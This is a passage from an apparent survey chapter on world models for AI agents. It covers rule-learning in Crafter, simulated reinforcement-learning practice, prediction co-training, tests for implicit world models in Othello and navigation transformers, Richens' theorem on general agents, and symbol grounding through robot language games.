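A world model can also be an ordinary program that people can read and correct, as in PatchWorld. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a harder case, where the world is partly random and the agent gets only one run to learn its rules.

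OneLife learns the rules of a version of Crafter, a survival game in which players gather wood, make tools and fight zombies. A language model explores the game once. It starts with the general information that survival games tend to involve enemies and crafting, but without this game's rules, and its only goal is to discover them. Afterwards, OneLife compares the game state before and after each step. For every detail that changed, it prompts a language model to write a small Python rule with a condition and an effect. For example, a rule might apply when a zombie is near the player and predict that the zombie moves closer.

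Many of these rules are wrong, so OneLife gives each one a weight. If several rules predict the same detail o, the probability of a value v is

p(o = v) ∝ ∏ᵢ φᵢ(v)^θᵢ

where φᵢ(v) is the probability that rule i gives to v, and θᵢ is the rule's weight. Suppose one rule gives an 80 per cent chance that a zombie moves left and 20 per cent that it moves right, and another gives 30 and 70. With both weights at 1, the products are 0.24 and 0.14, so the combined chance of a move to the left is 0.24 / 0.38, or 63 per cent. If the second rule keeps predicting badly, fitting the weights to the recorded steps pushes its weight towards zero, and the estimate returns to 80 per cent. Each step affects only the weights of rules that applied to it.

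Khan and colleagues tested whether OneLife could pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, where the others broke the game's rules. It ranked the true state first 18.7 per cent of the time, so an impossible state came first in more than four out of five cases. Random guessing scored 8.5 per cent, and the same rules with weights fitted by an earlier method, PoE-World, scored 10.8 per cent. WorldCoder, which writes a single deterministic program, scored zero. OneLife did better than PoE-World in 16 of 23 types of situation.

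The model did better at planning. For each of three scenarios, the researchers wrote a good plan and a bad one, such as making a sword before fighting zombies versus attacking them at once. The plans averaged about 18 steps. OneLife simulated both plans and chose the better one in all three scenarios. This is weak evidence, since guessing would get all three right one time in eight, and the model didn't have to come up with the plans. This version of Crafter also shows the learner the game's complete state. At a real command line, a rule-writing system would first have to work out which hidden facts its rules should mention.

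### Practising in a simulation

Software agents can practise inside a world model, as Dreamer does. The Qwen team trained agents by reinforcement learning against Qwen-AgentWorld and tested them on real tasks. These are the results for agents with 35 billion parameters:

| Test | Before practice | Comparison | After practice with Qwen-AgentWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwenClawBench, everyday computer tasks | 47.9 | 47.8, practising with a general model as the simulator | 55.0 |
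| Tool Decathlon, tasks across 32 applications | 32.4 | 31.5, without special instructions to the simulator | 36.1 |
| MCPMark, tasks with many tool calls | 21.5 | 24.6, without special instructions to the simulator | 33.8 |
| WideSearch, collecting facts from the web | 34.0 | 45.6, practising with a real search engine | 50.3 |

The quality of the simulator evidently matters, since practising with a general model brought no gain on QwenClawBench. The simulator's instructions also matter. For the tool-use tests, they specified the hidden contents of databases, when to return errors or partial results, and what the agent had to achieve. The team derived these instructions from successful runs in real environments, so the simulator extended real experience rather than replacing it.

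For search tasks, the simulator generated fictional worlds, such as one with a 2029 ranking of smartphones that do not exist. An agent can't answer questions about these worlds from memory or mistake the invented facts for real ones. The simulated search results also deliberately omitted full answers, so the agent learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4 per task, while the agent trained with a real search engine dropped to 1.5. This may explain why simulated practice worked better over the 60 training steps in the comparison. If so, the advantage came from harder exercises, and a real search engine with shortened results might have worked just as well.

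### Prediction as an extra lesson for the policy

Training a policy to predict can also improve it even if it never runs a simulation. The Qwen team used reinforcement learning to train an agent model only to predict single results, then tested it on tasks. Its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 64.5 to 67.9 on the software engineering test SWE-bench Verified. On BFCL v4, a test of tool calls unlike anything in the prediction training, it rose from 62.3 to 71.3.

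In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the extra training, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and it ran out of time trying variations. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject unknown recipients before checking the route, and it fixed the list of recipients instead. The predictions the model wrote in its reasoning during such tasks were right 78.3 per cent of the time, up from 69.9 per cent. But the comparison model had no equivalent reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may come from extra practice at reasoning rather than from learning what actions do.

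Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, have better evidence on this point. Their method, PaW, adds prediction to ordinary reinforcement learning. Each step of practice already records an action and its result, so the same network can learn to choose the action and to predict the result:

loss = loss for choosing actions + λ × loss for predicting results

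λ, the weight on the prediction loss, is one minus the average reward as a fraction of the maximum. If the agent earns half the possible reward on a task, λ is 0.5, and λ approaches zero as the reward approaches the maximum.

The usual prediction loss does not work well here because results contain random text such as session numbers. Suppose the model gives a random digit string a probability of 0.01 and a more learnable word 0.2. The standard loss weights each token's update by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, which gives 0.99 for the random string and 0.8 for the word. PaW's loss uses p(1 − p), which gives about 0.01 and 0.16, so the word counts about 16 times as much as the random string. PaW's loss also ignores tokens once their probability exceeds 0.2.

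With a model of 1.5 billion parameters and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, success rates changed as follows:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop, an online shopping task |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With PaW | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| With PaW, but results shuffled between actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| With PaW, but random text as the results | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| With PaW, but the standard prediction loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |

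Most of PaW's gain disappears when actions are paired with the wrong results, which is good evidence that the agent benefits from learning what its actions do. PaW adds about 2 per cent to training time and no extra computation when the agent runs. A Llama model that almost never earned a reward went from 4 to 62 per cent on WebShop, because predictions gave it something to learn from while rewards were rare. The gains are smaller for stronger models. At 7 billion parameters, they were 3 points on ALFWorld, 4 on WebShop and only about 1 on question answering with a search engine. Lu and colleagues have not tested PaW on harder tasks such as software engineering.

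### Looking ahead, with and without a tutorial

Several systems for operating computers plan with a world model, and some also look up written instructions for the task. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues examined how much each part contributes.

In their set-up, a policy proposes three actions and a judge picks one. The judge is the same language model as the policy, with a different prompt. They collected tutorials for 360 everyday desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and 169 scientific software tasks from ScienceBoard. For 110 of the desktop tasks, a person found a tutorial online and checked that following it completed the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the rest after searching the web and looking at the initial screen.

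The judge then worked either without predictions, with a language model's description of what each action would lead to, or with real screenshots of the future. To get the screenshots, the researchers carried out each proposed action on the virtual machine, recorded what happened and restored the earlier state. No learned model could predict the next screen better than this. These are the success rates on OSWorld for Qwen3-VL-32B, with up to 50 actions per task and a look-ahead of two steps:

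| What the judge saw | No tutorial | With a tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed actions only | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Predicted descriptions as well | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| Real future screenshots as well | 50.6% | 57.7% |

The tutorial alone added 10 points, and perfect foresight alone added about 3. With a tutorial, perfect foresight added almost nothing, and predicted descriptions lowered performance, partly because they contained invented details. Results on ScienceBoard were similar. The newer Qwen3.8-27B solved 30.4 per cent of those tasks with neither aid, 48.3 per cent with tutorials, and 49.3 per cent with tutorials and two steps of real screenshots.

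None of the gains from real screenshots was statistically significant once the agent had a tutorial, but a small benefit is still quite possible. With three steps of look-ahead and the longer limit on OSWorld, all three models scored 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than without look-ahead, and on ScienceBoard the two models tested gained 1.6 and 2.2 points. Any benefit would have to justify several extra model calls for every action.

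One explanation is that a tutorial already describes what the right actions do. Most of its benefit came from helping the policy propose better actions. If all three proposed actions are bad, the judge can't choose a good one, however well it predicts their outcomes. On OSWorld, the agent scored 55.4 per cent when only the policy had the tutorial and 47.9 per cent when only the judge had it.

The judge also made poor use of the future states it was shown. Gemini classified 2,116 failed attempts that had real screenshots. The most common problem was misjudging whether the task was complete, which made the agent stop too early. The next most common was losing track of progress, which often led the judge to repeat an action that had already failed. Look-ahead did help in some tasks where the tutorial left out a step, particularly when the agent had too few actions to try alternatives or when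 the effect was obvious on screen.

The result seems solid for the systems that Nguyen and colleagues tested. It does not depend on Gemini knowing more than the agents, because human-checked tutorials worked about as well as the others on the 110 tasks that had both kinds (74.5 against 75.0 per cent). But every agent was a Qwen model, and no judge was trained to use predictions. A judge that could tell when a task was finished might gain much more from the same screenshots. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of embodied agents that also found little benefit from a perfect world model, for the same reason, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to desktops.

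The tutorials were also unusually good, since each one addressed the exact task. An employee's agent working with undocumented internal software would be closer to the condition without a tutorial, where foresight added about 3 points. The study counts only completed tasks on machines that the researchers could reset, so it does not measure whether looking ahead would stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder on a machine that nobody can restore.

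## Testing whether an agent has a world model

An agent can succeed at a task without a world model, so success alone is weak evidence that it has one. If a system has a separate world model, as Dreamer does, researchers can compare that model's predictions with what happens, as they do when they test a video model's physics. A policy or a language model has no separate part to check, so any world model it has must be implicit in the network that produces its actions or words. Researchers have four main tests for an implicit model, which examine the network's internal activity, how it treats different histories, how it learns new tasks, and how it chooses between goals.

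### Reading the state and then changing it

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The network received only transcripts, which list the squares in the order players filled them. It learned to predict the next square, and its predictions were nearly always legal moves, although nobody had given it the rules or shown it a board.

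To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, small models that read a chosen fact from another model's internal activity. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + b

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the activity. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until a high score means, for example, that a certain square holds a black disc. If the probe is also right about games outside its training data, the activity contains information about that square.

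But a powerful enough probe could compute the board itself by replaying the game from a stored list of moves, even if the network never computed the board. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and they check that the same probe does much worse on an untrained network.

A simple probe can also miss information that the network stores in an unexpected form. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from later work on Othello. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes work much better when they look for whether a disc belongs to the player about to move than when they look for its colour. A disc is black if it belongs to the mover on black's turn, or to the opponent on white's turn. Changing only the turn, or only whether the disc belongs to the mover, reverses the colour, and no weighted sum with a single cut-off can reproduce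 this pattern. A simple probe for colour can therefore fail even if the network's activity contains both facts.

An accurate probe shows only that the network's activity contains the information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers edit the activity and check whether the network's behaviour changes. Suppose a row in Othello contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order, and it is black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If researchers edit the activity so that the probe reads the middle disc as black, a network that uses this information should stop predicting that move, unless another line of discs makes it legal. Li and colleagues made such edits, and the network's predictions changed to match the edited board.

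Passing both parts is good evidence that the network represents the present state and that this representation affects its behaviour. It doesn't show that the network can predict the board several moves ahead. The representation may also be less orderly than the probe suggests. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and others, which found that an Othello network's calculations looked like a "bag of heuristics", a collection of separate rules of thumb. Such rules could get most squares right and still fail in unusual positions. The same caution applies to later studies that probe models trained on text for colour and location.

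### Comparing histories

Another way to test a model of a game is to check whether its next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect 4 to show that a model can do well on this test with no information about the board. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column has 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states.

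Their own tests check more than one move ahead. They apply to worlds with a finite number of states, where each move from a given state leads to exactly one next state. A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s implies that if two states of such a world really are different, some sequence of moves is possible from one and not from the other. That sequence may be long, so checking one move isn't enough.

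The first test, compression, takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. For example, driving east and then north often leads to the same corner as driving north and then east. A model allows a continuation if it gives every step a probability of more than 1 per cent. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one history and scored the pair zero if the model ruled out any of the 30 after the other history.

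The second test, distinction, compares what the model allows after histories that lead to different states. Suppose a driver at corner P can go east, or north twice, while a driver at corner Q can go north only once and cannot go east. The shortest continuations possible only from P are "east" and "north, north". Suppose the model allows "east" after the route to P but not after the route to Q, and allows "north, north" after both. It also wrongly allows "west" after the route to P, but not after the route to Q. The model captures one of the two real differences, so its recall is 0.5. One of the two differences it draws is real, so its precision is also 0.5.

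To apply these tests, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers to predict the next direction in three sets of routes: shortest routes, shortest routes under randomly varied traffic, and random walks. They also trained a simple probe to read the current intersection from each transformer's activations.

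| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varied traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. Its activity also indicated its location 91 per cent of the time. Yet it usually treated two histories differently even when they led to the same place.

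Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a street map from the generated routes. For the network trained on random walks, the map had to include streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors do not explain the impossible streets.

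The problem shows up when a driver meets a detour. To simulate detours, the researchers gave each step a fixed probability of having the network's chosen direction replaced by a random legal one. At a probability of 1 per cent, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. At 50 per cent, none of its routes were valid, while 97 per cent of those from the network trained on random walks were.

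The Othello networks differ in a similar way. Li and colleagues had trained one on championship games and another on artificial games, and the two did about equally well on the legal-move test and the probe. Vafa and colleagues found that the network trained on artificial games scored 0.98 on compression, while the championship network scored 0.00. When random legal moves replaced a tenth of the networks' moves, the artificial-game network completed 97 per cent of games legally and the championship network completed 5 per cent. So whether "the Othello model" has a world model depends on which network is meant. A likely reason for the difference is that expert games, like shortest routes, rarely include the unusual situations that would teach a network the full rules.

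A model that passes both tests behaves as if it tracks the correct state, at least for the continuations the researchers tried. The tests don't require access to the model's internal activity, but someone has to know the true states. They also check only which moves are possible, not how likely each result is.

Failing a compression test can make an agent's world model look worse than it is. One bad continuation in 30 fails a trial, and the network trained on random walks failed half its trials but handled detours well. Vafa and colleagues had to test language models by asking them questions instead of reading off probabilities. GPT-4, since superseded, solved every fully specified seating puzzle for three people but scored only 0.21 on compression. Some of its failures may have been ordinary reasoning mistakes about a single statement.

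### Giving the model a few examples of a new task

A scientist with a good theory can draw conclusions from a handful of measurements. Vafa and colleagues (2025) base a test for world models on this idea. They train a model further on a small amount of data from a new task and look at how it extends the pattern to other cases. A model's inductive bias is the kinds of pattern it tends to pick up from limited data.

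In a simple case, an agent starts at the first of five positions in a line and moves left, moves right or stays put. The histories "right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model on a few labelled histories. A model that relies on position should give both histories the same label. Repeating this with new random labels shows how consistently the model treats histories that end at the same position alike, and how well it separates histories that end at different positions. A perfect score on each measure is 1.

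All the networks in this experiment had learned to predict only legal moves. The transformer scored 0.48 for treating identical states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer's identical-state score was 0.70 after learning to predict moves and 0.71 without that training, so the training had not made it rely more on the board.

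The networks seemed to rely on which moves were legal. When Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello network to predict the board, it often got some discs wrong, but its predicted board allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. Knowing the legal moves is enough to predict the next move, but two boards that allow the same moves now can allow different ones later.

Their main experiment was about planets. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton explained them with a force that also applies to other problems:

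F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of position accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation (an R² above 0.9999). They then trained it on 1 per cent of the true force values in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

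They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that described the predicted forces. It found a different law in each of five samples, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five did not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

This comparison is a little unfair because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. The transformer therefore had little chance of inferring that mass, which is one of the factors in the force. That might explain its errors in the relative strength of the force on different planets, but not why most of the formulas leave out distance.

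*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the way the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, like a word, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. In the trained network, the best simple probe for the coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, the network can't calculate 1/r². In smaller experiments with waves, Liu and colleagues found a scaling rule which implies that a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn their order equally well.

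They replaced the symbols with ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs, so that the network learned to tolerate its own errors. They also varied how many past positions it could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

rₜ₊₁ = 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aΔt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. Two past positions are therefore enough, as long as the network can work out the acceleration. With a long history, it can skip that step by fitting an ellipse and following the curve. Liu and colleagues report that networks with a long history did fit ellipses, while those with a short history developed internal representations of force.

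The original failure reflects one way of training a transformer rather than a limit of transformers in general. But the first kind of test detects a representation of force, which doesn't settle whether the network would apply Newton's law when learning a new task from a few examples.

Passing this third test shows that the model generalises as if it used the proposed states, which matters to anyone who wants to adapt it. On Othello, networks with better scores also learned new tasks that depend on the board better, such as judging which player has more discs. A failure is harder to interpret, because the extra training changes the network and may not draw on everything the network has already learned.

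### Recovering the transition function from choices

The fourth test uses only an agent's choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains an approximate transition function. The paper also shows how to extract that function.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always observes the current state, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same over time, that there are at least two actions, and that the agent's policy takes a goal as input and makes no random choices.

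A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a list of alternative sequences where completing any one counts as success. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent must be competent at goals up to depth n, meaning its chance of success on each is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 54 per cent.

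Let p be the true probability of some transition and p̂ the estimate extracted from the policy. The theorem states that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The extraction works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a researcher wants to find the probability that the robot arm succeeds in grasping the mug, which was 0.8 in the earlier example. The researcher offers the arm two goals, each requiring ten grasps, with the mug back on the bench before each grasp. For the first goal, the arm must begin by raising itself, and then at most k grasps must succeed. For the second, it must begin by lowering itself, and then more than k must succeed. The arm can't influence how many grasps succeed, since it has to perform the same action every time. It can only choose the goal that is more likely to come true, and its first movement reveals its choice.

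| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | More than k |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | More than k |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | At most k |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | At most k |

As the researcher raises k, the arm's first movement changes at k = 8, which gives an estimate of 8/10, or 0.8. An arm with a failure rate of 0.1 would switch at the same point, because it may choose the worse goal only if that goal is at least nine-tenths as likely to succeed as the better one. The goals' chances of success here, 32 against 68 per cent and 38 against 62 per cent, are too far apart for that.

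The first movement adds one sub-goal and each attempt adds two, so a goal with ten attempts has depth 21. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101 (50 attempts), the error is at most about 0.075 for a transition with probability 0.5. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. The theorem therefore allows a very capable agent to treat an accident that happens one time in a hundred as impossible.

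Halving the bound requires goals about four times as deep. Deeper goals can also offset a high failure rate. An agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 901 gives the same bound as the agent above.

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They used a simpler query, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. For agents trained on 500 random steps, the estimates had an average error of 0.171 with goals of depth 10, and deeper goals reduced it only to 0.155. With 10,000 steps, the error was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 200 or more. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the estimates were still fairly accurate.

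However, these agents planned with an explicit world model. The queries had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices alone. It doesn't show that agents trained without an explicit model develop one.

Richens and colleagues also prove a negative result for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. An arm would choose to place the mug quickly rather than slowly whether the chances of success were 60 and 50 per cent or 6 and 5 per cent. No method can derive any limits on the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal for such goals.

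### Random policies and hidden states

The original theorem does not cover agents that act partly at random or cannot observe the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both cases.

For random policies, the failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise the agent could toss a coin over every either-or goal and still meet the requirement, and we would learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker, with the bound rising from about 0.075 to 0.12 for a failure rate of 0.1, a depth of 101 and a true probability of 0.5.

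Surprisingly, the result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals still refer to the true states. There is no deadline, so after its first action a blind agent can move at random until the required transitions have occurred. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell. The agent needs knowledge only for its first decision, when it has to choose the more likely goal.

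Cifuentes points out that the result fails if goals refer to observations instead, because a blind agent could then be optimal without any information about the world. The result might also fail if the agent is penalized for taking too long. Robots and software agents usually face hidden states, deadlines and goals that someone checks by observation, so neither version of the theorem guarantees much about them yet.

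Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. With ten attempts, the original either-or goal covers all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. The simpler kind has only two alternatives, such as "seven successful grasps in a row" or "one failed grasp". If grasps succeed 80 per cent of the time, the chance of seven successes in a row is 21 per cent, the chance of one failure on a single attempt is 20 per cent, and the chance of eight successes in a row is 17 per cent. An optimal arm would therefore choose seven successes over one failure, but one failure over eight successes. From those two choices, one can infer that the grasp's true probability of success is between about 0.796 and 0.812.

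### Whether an agent can use the world as its own model

Brooks claimed that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot can look at its surroundings instead of predicting them. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to this view. An agent with an either-or goal must commit to one option before it attempts any of the grasps, so it can't replace prediction with looking.

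The theorem doesn't apply to Brooks's robots, which had a small set of behaviours and did not accept arbitrary sequences of goals. The negative result supports part of his case, since an agent that only ever has to choose the best next action doesn't need transition probabilities. But the theorem does rule out an agent that can handle many long, varied goals without having learned how its environment works.

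People often summarise Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem as saying that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues argue that it proves much less. It shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its environment as predictable as possible has a policy without random choices, and Conant and Ashby count that policy as a model. But the policy might choose the same action in every state, like a heater that is always on, and nobody could use that to predict the room's temperature. The newer theorem recovers actual transition probabilities.

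Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent which adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. This is a stronger requirement than learning a transition function. Suppose that a large log file and a full disk always appear together on the backup machine. The transition function can give the probability of finding both without specifying whether the log fills the disk or the full disk causes errors that lengthen the log. The probabilities are enough to plan with while nothing changes. If someone moves the log to another disk, the agent needs to know which causes which.

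Richens and colleagues use this earlier result to question part of the first test. If researchers edit a network's representation of the state and require its behaviour to adapt sensibly, they are close to assuming that it already has a causal model. Using such edits to prove that it has a world model may therefore be circular. The objection seems weaker for Othello, where researchers can observe whether the predicted moves change instead of assuming they will.

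### Why containing a model is different from planning with one

The theorem shows that the policy contains information about the environment, but not that the agent consults this information when it acts. Suppose an engineer uses a perfect planner to work out the best first action for every either-or goal, stores the answers in a table and deletes the planner. An agent that looks up its first action in this table makes the same choices as the planner, and a researcher could recover the same probabilities from them. But the agent never predicts anything. The researcher obtains the probabilities by comparing many answers, which the agent never has to do.

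For real agents, a table like this would be impossibly large, so a compact network that handles very many goals probably computes something like predictions, though the theorem does not prove this. Showing that an agent plans would require evidence about its internal workings, such as an experiment in which editing a predicted future changes the action it chooses now.

The theorem also concerns the true transition function, which may differ from what the agent has learned. If an agent acts almost optimally according to a mistaken model, the same queries recover that mistaken model. An agent with an accurate model may fail the test because it plans badly, though a probe might still find the model.

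### Choosing a test

The choice depends mainly on what the tester can access and what the result is for.

| Situation | Suitable test | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The tester can read and edit the network's activity and wants to know whether a particular fact affects behaviour | Probe, then edit | Run the same probe on an untrained network |
| The tester knows the exact rules but sees only the outputs | Compare histories | Use continuations of several steps, because one step can hide the differences |
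| The tester plans to adapt the model to new tasks | Train it on small new tasks | Try more than one way of encoding the data |
| The agent accepts arbitrary goals and the tester needs probabilities | Offer either-or goals | Do not rely on the estimates for rare events |

The command-line program suits the second test well. A tester could create a file in one folder, then delete it, leave an identical folder alone, and check whether the program predicts the same results from later commands in both folders.

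Either-or goals require many queries even in a small environment. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With 50 attempts per goal, a tester who halves the range each time needs about six queries to find each switching point, or about 12,000 queries in total. A robot with a camera has too many states to test every transition, so the tester would have to pick out a few that matter.

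Before running any other test, testers can try the easy check from the taxi study, which is to replace a few of the agent's actions with unusual but legal ones and see whether the agent still reaches its goal.

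## Connecting symbols to what the agent has learned

The robot arm might predict exactly how a mug will slide when pushed and still be unable to use the word "mug". Researchers disagree about how much a designer may do to connect the word to what the arm has learned.

### Harnad's proposal

Harnad's point about dictionaries applies to a learner with no other language. An English speaker might just manage to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, as codebreakers manage with ancient scripts, because they know what people tend to write about. In Harnad's view, a program that only rearranges symbols has no first language to start from. Connecting a camera does not solve the problem by itself, because the hard part is picking out objects such as mugs from its signals.

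In Harnad's solution, the agent first stores copies of its sensory signals, which let it judge how alike two things look. It then uses neural networks to learn which features distinguish the members of a category from anything it might confuse them with, and attaches the category's name to this learned detector. The agent can then learn new terms as combinations of old ones. For example, if it has detectors for "horse" and "stripes", it can recognise its first zebra from the description "a horse with stripes".

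### What the designer may supply

*Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Taddeo and Floridi, 2005) sets a strict requirement for any solution, called the zero semantical commitment condition. The agent may not start with any meanings, and nobody who already understands the symbols may load meanings into it later. It may have sensors, motors and learning algorithms, as long as these contain no meanings.

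Taddeo and Floridi test Harnad's proposal on an imaginary robot called PERC, which has a camera and neural networks and is supposed to learn the category "quadruped animal". If PERC's networks learn from labelled examples, the category comes from whoever chose the labels. If they look for patterns without labels, they still need built-in biases toward certain patterns, and a person has to check whether the resulting groups make sense. Taddeo and Floridi conclude that in both cases the meaning comes from outside the robot. They review eight proposed solutions and find that all of them fail.

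Taddeo and Floridi published their own proposal, *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, in 2007. In it, an agent's first meanings are the internal states that go with its actions, such as the state a simple robot is in while it follows a wall. They hold that this robot meets their condition because it has no goals, built in or supplied.

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, replies to Taddeo and Floridi that an agent without goals cannot succeed or fail at anything, so it cannot use a symbol wrongly. Such a robot's internal states would mean no more than a sunflower's turning towards the sun. If the robot does have goals, someone supplied them, so it fails by their own standard.

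This seems right, and it suggests that nothing could meet the condition. Animals inherit their goals and many of their perceptual preferences from evolution, so they would fail too. The condition is more useful as a way of comparing procedures by what their designers put in:

| Procedure | What people supply | What the agent works out |
|---|---|---|
| Language games | Sensors, the rules of the game and the goal of being understood | Categories, words and the links between them |
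| Symbols from skills | The skills, each with a way to tell whether it can start now | The symbols and how each skill changes them |
| Following instructions | The words, with demonstrations or rewards to match | Which objects and movements go with which words |

### Words that robots invent

Luc Steels and various colleagues built agents that start with no words and no categories and develop both by playing games with each other. Steels, in *The Talking Heads experiment*, describes the first large trial, which ran from 1999 to 2001. The robots were pairs of steerable cameras facing a whiteboard with coloured shapes on it. The agents were programs that travelled over the internet between cameras in different cities. Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, explain how two agents play a round:

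1. Both agents look at the same scene, divide it into objects and measure each object's colour, size, position and so on.
2. The speaker picks one object and looks for a feature that distinguishes it from the others.
3. The speaker says its word for that feature. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables.
4. The hearer looks for an object that fits the word and points to it by turning its camera.
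5. If the hearer is right, both agents strengthen the link between the word and the feature and weaken competing links. If the hearer is wrong, they weaken the link they used. The speaker then points to the object, and the hearer guesses what the word might have meant.

The speaker creates new categories in the second step. Suppose three objects sit at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 of the way across the board, and the speaker is trying to name the first. Its only category for position so far is "left half", which also fits the second object. It therefore splits the left half in two, and the new category, "below 0.25", fits only the first object.

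The hearer cannot see which feature the speaker had in mind. If the leftmost object is also the only red one, the hearer may conclude that the word means "red". The mistake goes unnoticed until a scene appears where the leftmost object is blue. In the real experiment, the word "bozopite" meant "large" to some agents and "wide" to others, since large shapes are usually wide. Scenes with tall, narrow shapes separated the two meanings, and the agents eventually settled on one.

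During the first four months, just under 2,000 agents played 400,000 games. The games produced 8,000 words and 500 concepts. A shared vocabulary emerged within days, and about 100 words for features such as left, green and large became a stable core. People could also teach the agents words over the web, so the agents did not invent every word themselves.

Pointing was essential at the start. When someone accidentally knocked a camera out of alignment, the false feedback destroyed the agents' existing agreement. In simulations with 20 agents, no language formed while pointing was very unreliable, but once a language had formed, it survived when pointing became unreliable again.

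In later experiments, Sony's dog-like AIBO robots and humanoid QRIO robots played similar games. *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (Steels, 2008) reports that 20 agents reached almost complete success at naming colours. Agents that learned to tell colours apart without talking about them also succeeded, but their colour categories differed more from one agent to the next, because talking had made the other agents' categories more similar.

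### Whether language games solve the problem

Steels argues that these language-game experiments solve the symbol grounding problem, because nobody supplies the words or the categories and the agents' rising success shows that the links between them work. He says that Shakey, a robot from around 1970 that could follow typed commands about the objects in its rooms, did not solve it, because programmers had worked out by hand what "big" and "pyramid" should mean. He also excludes robots that learn words from labelled examples, since people still choose the examples and supply the categories.

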